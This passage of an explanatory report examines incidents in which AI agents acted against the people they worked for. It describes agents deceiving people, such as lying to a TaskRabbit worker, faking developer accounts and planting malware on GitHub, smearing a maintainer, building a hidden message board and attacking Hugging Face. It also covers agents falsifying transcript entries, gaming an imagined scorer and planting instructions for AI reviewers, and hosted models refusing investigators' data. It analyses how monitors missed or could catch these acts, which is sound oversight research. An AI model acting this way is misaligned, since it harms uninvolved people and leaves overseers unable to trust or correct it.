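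Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also built tooling that blocked all the described cases in the company's tests. This makes an exact repeat less likely. But because the tests covered known cases, they don't show how often the tooling would catch new ones or how many legitimate forms it would block. An agent that books medical appointments would be of little use if a monitor stopped every tenth booking.

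Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another real-time classifier, which looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get online. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have caught the false tip, because the agent's task was to use live web pages.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could also be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents and found that they would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and therefore judged that nobody had been harmed. A monitor might likewise accept an agent's description of a false police tip as sample text. It would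 be safer for the monitor to check where the form goes before considering what the agent thought it was doing.

The public knows about these cases because Anthropic chose to look for and disclose them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". The false tip supports this view, since the police could not check whether Anthropic's models had sent them other false tips.

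### Checking a form before and after it is sent

The agent wrote in the tip that it had seen someone, but no person had told it about such a sighting. Monitoring software could have compared the form with the agent's instructions and found no source for the claim. The form alone would not have been enough, because a real witness could ask an agent to submit the same words.

An agent could also ask its user to confirm before it sends anything to the police, a court or the emergency services. This would add little work for most users, who seldom send such forms. In an automated test there is no user to ask, so the agent would have to stop.

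The website could add a field for stating whether an automated system filled in the form. Some agents would answer truthfully, but nobody knows whether Haiku 4.5 would have, since it left the identity fields blank. A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake, but few agents sign their requests.

Police have a good reason not to demand much more than this, because witnesses to a murder may fear reprisals and some will come forward only if they can stay anonymous. A label showing only that an agent sent a tip would preserve most of that protection. Police would still have to decide how to treat labelled tips. If they discarded them all, they would lose true information from people who used an agent because, for example, they struggle to write in English.

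### When an agent asks a person to act

If the tip had reached a detective, the detective might have started knocking on doors. Residents would have seen a police officer, and the case file would have listed an anonymous tip as the reason for the visit. An agent can also get people to act for it more directly, by asking, paying, or applying pressure, as some open-source maintainers have found.

The best-known example of an agent hiring someone is a test from before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safety tests, describes what happened. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had GPT-4 message a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot.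 The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer.

The researchers assisted the model, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired someone by itself, but it is more useful for showing what each party would know afterwards. The website with the puzzle would have received a correct answer from a real person. The worker, if questioned, would have honestly said that the client had poor eyesight. Only the researchers' transcript showed that the client was an AI and that it had lied.

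By 2026, agents could hire people without passing as human. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened early that year, lets AI agents book people for tasks in the physical world. Its workers know from the start that a client may be an agent, but not necessarily who operates the agent or what the task is for. The number of people registered on such a site is a poor measure of how much agents use it, because people can sign up and never get a job, and companies can post jobs mainly for publicity. Payments for completed work would be a better measure.

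Imagine that an agent books a student to photograph a shop every morning for a week. The shop's owner notices and calls the police, who could then look for four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and memories | The student | The instructions and the client's username |
| Booking | The marketplace | The client's account, and perhaps that an agent made the booking |
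| Payment | A bank or payment company | Whose money paid for the work |
| Transcript | The operator or provider | Why the agent wanted the photographs |

This is a better trail than the one in Philadelphia. The owner can speak to the student, who can show the police the booking. The police can then ask a court to order the marketplace and the bank to hand over their records. The payment records may still lead to someone who had no idea what the agent was buying. A marketplace could help by storing an agent ID and the agent's description of the task with every booking.

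Asking the student who the client was may produce only an invented name, as it could have with the TaskRabbit worker. It would be more useful to ask which account sent the request, what reason the client gave, and whether the student still has the messages.

An agent's requests leave less evidence when they involve no payment. Suppose an office assistant agent wrongly tells a manager that a supplier has gone bankrupt and suggests phoning to cancel an order. The supplier could trace the call to the manager, but there would be no booking or payment record linking it to the agent. The manager might remember where the idea came from, but might be embarrassed to admit acting on it without checking. If the company had kept a copy of the conversation, it would show that the agent suggested the call.

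Anthropic's alignment researchers include "coaching a human proxy" among the agent failures in their case studies, and argue that concrete examples can help developers measure similar behaviour. There seem to be no published figures on how often a provider's monitors or a marketplace's checks detect agents that recruit people. Researchers could measure both rates by having agents book consenting workers for harmless and suspicious errands, then giving one team the transcripts and another only the booking records. A third team could start from the finished errand, as the shop's owner would, and try to find out who ordered it.

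## Agents behind false or ownerless accounts on GitHub

The agent that wrote to the Philadelphia police left the name field empty. On GitHub, however, a website where programmers share and collaborate on code, an agent needs an account, so its contributions always appear under a name, though that name may not be traceable to anyone. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test opened several accounts and posed as human developers. Five months earlier, another agent had worked under an account that people soon recognised as an AI's, but nobody could say who ran it.

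Both agents were trying to get code into open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. An outsider proposes a change by submitting a "pull request", and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. If the maintainer accepts malicious code, everyone who installs the software may receive it, which security researchers call a supply-chain attack.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

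The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

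In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and set out to plant malware in a GitHub project so that the machine would download it. The project belonged to developers unconnected with the test.

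The maintainers received a proposed change with malware hidden in it, and emails from someone who claimed to be a human user. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and publicly warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then rewrote the history of its code, called the malicious part an accident and used fake accounts to vouch for the change. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent timed these endorsements to look like independent feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

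The maintainer refused the change. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code but does not explain how, so it isn't clear how much the outside developer's warning contributed. The agent was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit of how much text it could process, which suggests that AISI did not stop the attack.

### An alert about the wrong thing

AISI learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July.

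AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and had no monitor designed to watch the runs live, so an agent that reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. The Tor alert led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs, more than 212,000 messages in total, to look for others like it.

The transcript already contained one possible warning. A smaller model summarises Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that a refusal to help with social engineering interrupted the summary at one point, after which the summary resumed. A live monitor could pause the run after such a refusal, although nobody has published how often summaries contain refusals when nothing is wrong.

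AISI operated the agent, so it had the full transcripts and could link the false accounts to the run that created them. The maintainers could learn that the accounts were malicious, but they would have had little reason to suspect a British government institute. AISI told GitHub before publishing its findings on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

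Sometimes more than one run used the same account. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who linked an account to an operator would therefore still have needed to match a message to a transcript to establish which run wrote it.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had added live monitoring and tighter internet controls and was resuming most of its evaluations. It had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for unnoticed cases of similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

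### What Anthropic and AISI found in the transcript

On 23 October, both organisations published analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) replayed the worst run many times without real internet access, starting at different points and sometimes editing the record of what had happened so far. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used a similar method. It edited the summary that the model relied on in place of its full history, then let the model continue while another program simulated responses from the internet.

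| Who ran the replay | Starting point | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Model's reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
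| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Attacked in every sample |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | The same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

Pointing out the harm seems to have made a large difference in Anthropic's early replays and none in AISI's. The timing may explain this, because Anthropic made its edit before the attack started, while AISI made its edit when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". The edits also differed in kind, since Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning and AISI gave it new facts. The result of 3 in 25 for the explicit ban is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

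Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the model and questioned it about the maintainer. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked anyway. A monitor that interviewed the agent could therefore have received the right answer and let the attack continue.

Checking the agent's reasoning for concern about harm would also have been unreliable. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked mentioned harm to real people. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported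 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it.

Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and, according to Bot Mutiny, had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering on real people, even in internal tests. It judged the agent's disregard for its limits slightly less severe than in the earlier case where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, because this time the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made success almost impossible. The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, since AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

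The organisations' accounts also differ on a smaller point. AISI's August report says no agent attacked AISI's own systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs and found that in six of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. Both statements could be true if that computer was part of the isolated test environment.

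Anthropic and AISI disagree mainly about why newer models behave better. In Anthropic's replays, newer Claude models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. In AISI's own 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so 0.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested.

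AISI's caution seems right, since neither set of simulations can separate the two explanations. Newer models also don't always behave better. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

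### Open internet and no safeguards

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, but because of these conditions, that share is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers' agents do so. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

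Both conditions also exist outside laboratories. Agents that browse the web or fill in forms need internet access to be useful. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Those customers may be as careful and experienced as AISI was, but that does not guarantee they will avoid similar problems.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the incident mainly to people's choices: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This explains the malware well, since AISI had set a hacking task, but it explains the invented people less well because nobody asked the agent to deceive anyone.

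Classifiers that look for hacking would also have little to detect if an agent used false accounts to promote harmless code or attacked a maintainer only in words. An agent outside any official test had already attacked a maintainer this way.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request for a small speed improvement. Willison noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the code was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile displayed crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, software for running one's own agents. Shambaugh closed the request.

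The agent, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. It had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, and it accused him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to "shame me into accepting its changes".

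The post, the account and the exchange on GitHub were all public, but none of them showed who operated the agent. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed responsibility and that the agent was still active on the site. Shambaugh could answer the accusations in public, but he knew of no operator he could ask to switch the agent off.

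The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, days after the attack. The Decoder reports that the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The operator apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it before the agent published it. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, summarising Shambaugh's fourth post on the affair, adds that the operator had supervised the agent only lightly and used models from several providers.

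All of this depends on the word of an anonymous person who had an obvious reason to deny ordering the post. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and pointed out that people had been passing off their own activity as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The public record would look the same if a person had written the post or told the agent to write it.

The operator's and providers' logs could have helped settle this, though each provider would have held only its own part of the agent's activity. If the providers deleted their logs after the usual 30 days, the relevant text would have been gone by mid-March. An outsider would also have needed the operator's cooperation or a court order to see any of these logs.

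### Knowing it is an agent and knowing whose it is

| | AISI test | Matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| How the account appeared | As a human developer | As an AI agent |
| Who could link it to an operator | AISI, from its transcripts | The operator, and perhaps GitHub or the model providers |
| What brought the link to light | An alert about Tor traffic | The operator's own decision |
| How long the public waited | 10 days from the first unsanctioned action | Days, and then without a name |

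Recognising an agent can help a maintainer decide how to treat its code. Shambaugh did not need to know who ran MJ Rathbun to close its pull request. But someone who wants an agent stopped, a false claim withdrawn or damage paid for has to find the person or organisation responsible. Banning the account is a weak substitute because the operator can open another. An agent may also think of changing accounts without being told to, as Mythos 5 did when it considered switching to a new identity after people challenged it.

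From a label reading "AI agent", the maintainers in the AISI case would therefore have learned something important, but Shambaugh would have learned almost nothing. Software that detects agents doesn't identify who runs them either. Similarly, Reddit hid most of the Zurich team's accounts without learning who ran them. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that humans create agents and give them their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that", but they can do so only if somebody can identify them.

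### Would verifying accounts help?

In July 2026, Mythos 5 used Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's existing sign-up checks, then opened more than one account. Stronger checks might have stopped it. In AISI's simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack, its main reason was usually a practical obstacle. In one run, it gave up on opening a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA.

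This evidence is encouraging but limited. A language model simulated the internet in these tests, so they measured how the agent reacted to an obstacle, not whether GitHub's real obstacles would hold. An agent that gives up at a puzzle may try again when it can solve the puzzle or find an account that someone has already opened. Sign-up checks would not have stopped the later AISI agents from reusing an earlier agent's accounts.

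Checking who runs an account is different from checking for a human. If MJ Rathbun's operator had shown GitHub an identity document, the agent could still have published its post, but GitHub would have known whom to contact. GitHub could have kept the name private, as a number-plate registry does. Identity checks would help most with careless operators, because a determined fraudster could pay someone else to pass them.

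Requiring all GitHub users to identify themselves would also burden honest programmers. Some contribute under invented names to hide their work from an employer or avoid harassment, and they would have to trust GitHub to protect their identities. A less burdensome rule would require identification only when an account runs an agent, but Mythos 5's accounts were presented as human and would have escaped it.

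### Would closer review help?

Reviewers kept the code out in both cases. In the AISI test, this required both the maintainer's refusal and an outsider who took the trouble to run the suspicious code safely. AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

Two rejections don't show how often reviewers miss malicious code. If a maintainer accepts a well-disguised change, it looks like any other improvement until someone discovers what it does, so reviewers' failures are less likely to become known than their successes. Reviewers on a busy project are also volunteers with limited time, while an agent can keep writing to them until its budget runs out.

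Some precautions would take little effort. Maintainers can give no weight to praise from accounts with no history, which would have made Mythos 5's invented supporters useless. Projects can require two maintainers to approve changes to sensitive parts of the code. Banning all new accounts would go too far, because it would exclude many beginners. Projects try to attract beginners with the label "Good first issue", which was on the task that MJ Rathbun chose.

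Projects could use AI reviewers to handle the volume, but an agent can target those too. In five of the eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the review, according to XenoSpectrum. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to flag a change but not approve one without a person's agreement.

Careful review also does little to protect the reviewer. Shambaugh kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, and the agent attacked him for it.

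## The message board that OpenAI's agents built

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI wrote to one another inside the company's own research systems, unlike the agents on GitHub, whose messages any visitor could read. About 700 of the OpenAI agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the messages and the agents' transcripts all along, but it did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

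### From a request for help to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents all fetched software from the same internal package repository, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

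On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that the flaw it had to use could never lead to the flag. It had noticed other agents using the repository, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents found the folder and answered the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

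The agents left about 63,000 short notes in abbreviated English, with words such as "HELP" and "ANSWER" in capitals. They signed the notes with invented names, often based on their tasks, such as PHASEONE10841. They also encoded about 6,000 files and split them into fragments. Anyone who opened the folder could still have seen that agents were talking to each other, so this was not steganography. The messages went largely unread because they were in a place meant for storing software.

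The agents soon organised themselves. A newcomer with a large budget replaced the board's creator as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this scorer or fool it, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

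On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public web and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

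### What OpenAI noticed

The July board was not the first. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in the repository in May, during training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several occasions when its staff or software picked up part of what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
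| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The repository had failed after heavy use by agents | OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared the board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the repository's access rights | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

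People therefore saw a message board at least twice before the attack. OpenAI had a record, and staff had looked at it, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood its importance and could stop the runs. The company says some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

The alerts came from side effects of the agents' activity, as in the British test, where an alert about Tor traffic exposed the attack on a GitHub project. None came from software designed to detect communication between agents. Clearing the board also achieved little, because agents found a new way to post messages the day after the evaluations resumed.

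OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the other agents. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so replaying the same incident may overstate how well they work. A useful test would also need new cases and a false-alarm rate.

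In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. The monitors might well catch a repeat of what happened in July, but they might not catch agents that were trying to avoid them.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face discovered the attack independently, using a language model to find suspicious signals in its security data. By 13 July it had cut off the agents' access. It then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried hosted models, but they refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a downloadable model instead.

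Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, correctly attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had a detailed record of the attack, but it had no operator to contact and did not know which model the agents ran on. It considered both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and a downloadable model.

OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents.

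After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face then reported that it had come across the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

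OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Both companies had records of the same credentials, which they matched after someone at OpenAI asked about them. They did not need to read the agents' messages. The match would probably have taken longer if the agents had not left the credentials in the storage account, although the server name also gave Hugging Face a clue that pointed towards OpenAI.

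### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI

Attributing the attack to OpenAI did not show which agents had done what, or why. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out. OpenAI gave them two main sources. One was a 20 July copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up the messages and pieces of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

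The invented names on the board did not identify runs, so the investigators had to match messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but many transcripts had gaps, so a little over 90% of the activity was actually recorded in them.

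Agents had started another board in a different part of the repository five hours before the main one, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the repository. Wijk and colleagues think the outside channels carried only a small share of the total.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far too much for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

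The AI readers could also be too sympathetic to the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first reader's account might have sounded too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change.

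GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for this work because it had also taken part in the attack, powering about 5% of the agents involved. An unreleased research model powered the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. The number of messages doesn't depend much on the AI readers' judgement, and the chronology can be compared with those from OpenAI and Hugging Face, but conclusions about the agents' motives depend far more on that judgement.

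### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the terms. It chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July and excluded the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the research model to test explanations, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It could also decline to invite the same people back.

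Wijk and colleagues answer part of this in their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment apart from the free model access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and provided far more transcripts. They also reply that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI readers.

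They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. But the admission is a good argument for giving investigators a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

The limits on scope matter most for the investigators' negative findings. For example, they saw no agent successfully change the record of its earlier actions, but they did not examine any transcripts from the week when agents had the greatest access to OpenAI's systems. They say they can't rule out that an agent did so that week.

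### False entries in the transcripts

The agents managed to falsify new entries. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have produced a particular word, but the transcript showed a different word. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, fairly obvious trials.

The agents wanted to fool the scorer they imagined, but their reasoning shows little interest in fooling people. They did not try to falsify that reasoning, and often described their plans openly. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% by looser criteria.

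The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of recorded actions that were false. It is probably an underestimate of how many agents tampered, since the AI classifier missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways, including one by the agent that had started the board. Almost all the transcripts came from agents that used the board, so the figure doesn't measure how often other agents falsify their records.

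This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI may mean that nobody altered its logs after the system wrote them, in which case the logs could still contain false entries copied exactly from false tool output.

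If this is right, sealing the log against later changes would only have preserved the false entry. An investigator would need a second record that the agent cannot control, such as a network log kept on a separate machine. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the network log shows a large upload at the same moment, one of them is wrong. The affected party's records can provide another check, but the agents had also gained deep access to Hugging Face's servers, so its records were not entirely out of their reach.

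METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Companies already protect passwords and payment systems this way. Agent transcripts have often had less protection because people thought of them as research records, but after an incident a transcript may be the main evidence of what the agent did.

### Cheating without an instruction

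Agents gave each other orders on the message board, where an investigator could look them up. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also pointed to what others were doing. Axios quotes one that recognised the attack was outside its task and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Because the board contained both orders and examples, it is hard to say how much difference the examples made.

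The use of message boards seems to have spread partly by example. OpenAI found that an agent would often leave a note or file in a shared system, usually as a memory aid, and that other agents that came across it realised they could use the system to communicate. According to Wijk and colleagues, participation in the attack also rose quickly, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Some of those agents were following assignments, and others may simply have judged that the attack had become more promising, so the rise can't be attributed to example alone. One agent that saw what the others were doing called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join.

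A controlled test could separate the effect of example from the effect of orders. Suppose a company gives 200 agents the same task and shows 100 of them, chosen at random, a teammate's cheat without telling them to copy it. If 40 of those 100 agents cheat and only 5 of the other 100 do, about 35 of the 40 cheats would not have happened without the example. But nobody could tell from a single transcript whether its cheat was one of the 35.

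This kind of influence is hard to find in a log. The transcript may show that an agent saw a teammate's work and then cheated, but with no order or request in between, a search for suspicious instructions would find nothing. The kind of responsibility chain that *Auditable Agents* proposes would link the cheating to the agent and the person who started that agent, and could be complete without including the teammate. Investigators would have to record what each agent saw of the others' work, then compare groups that saw different things.

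Blocking the first agent that cheats may not be enough either, because other agents could still see the cheat in the shared record and try it themselves. It would be safer to remove the cheat from the record, keep a copy for investigators, and check any agent that had already seen it.

### Watching the repository and the group

In July, monitoring the repository itself would probably have been the easiest way to find the board. By 20 July, the affected part of the repository contained about 18.8 million entries besides the messages. Based on a random sample, Wijk and colleagues believe that over 90% of these related to cheating on cyber tasks and under 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who opened even a few entries at random would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong.

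The proportion may have been lower in the first hours, but more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server. In that time, a daily check for unexpected folders, or for agents writing to a service they needed only for downloads, could have found the board. Such a check takes little work because it doesn't require reading any transcripts.

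However, it would work only for the places on the list. Agents had used both outside services and several parts of the repository, and any service that lets one agent leave something for another can carry messages. A company could reduce the number of places to check by giving each run its own copy of the repository, though this would take more storage and computing.

Looking at many runs together can reveal a channel that nobody thought to list. Suppose a company starts 20,000 runs, 1,200 of which join a message board. A weak monitor reads each run separately, catches 5% of those on the board and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 60 true alarms and 188 false ones, so a reviewer who opens them one at a time will mostly find nothing. But if software groups the alarms by the files and services each run used, the 60 true ones will point to the same folder, while the false ones will probably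 be scattered. (A technical fault that affects many runs could also produce a cluster, so somebody would still have to look.)

Agents that are supposed to be isolated should also know nothing about one another's discoveries. On 11 July, hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to Hugging Face within hours, which would be very unlikely if they were working independently. Copies of one model given similar problems may have the same idea, so similar behaviour alone is weaker evidence of communication. Matching details that an agent could hardly guess, such as a stolen password or another agent's invented name, would be much stronger evidence.

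OpenAI says it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluation runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also adding decoys and a common standard of network monitoring across its research systems. The 30-minute rule may matter most, because in June staff found a message board and let the evaluation continue.

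A company can compare runs this way only when it holds all the transcripts. If agents from several companies exchanged messages on a public website, each company would have only its own agents' side of the conversation. The website's owner could see all the messages, but might not know that agents had written them.

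## Hidden signals between models and the tests for detecting them

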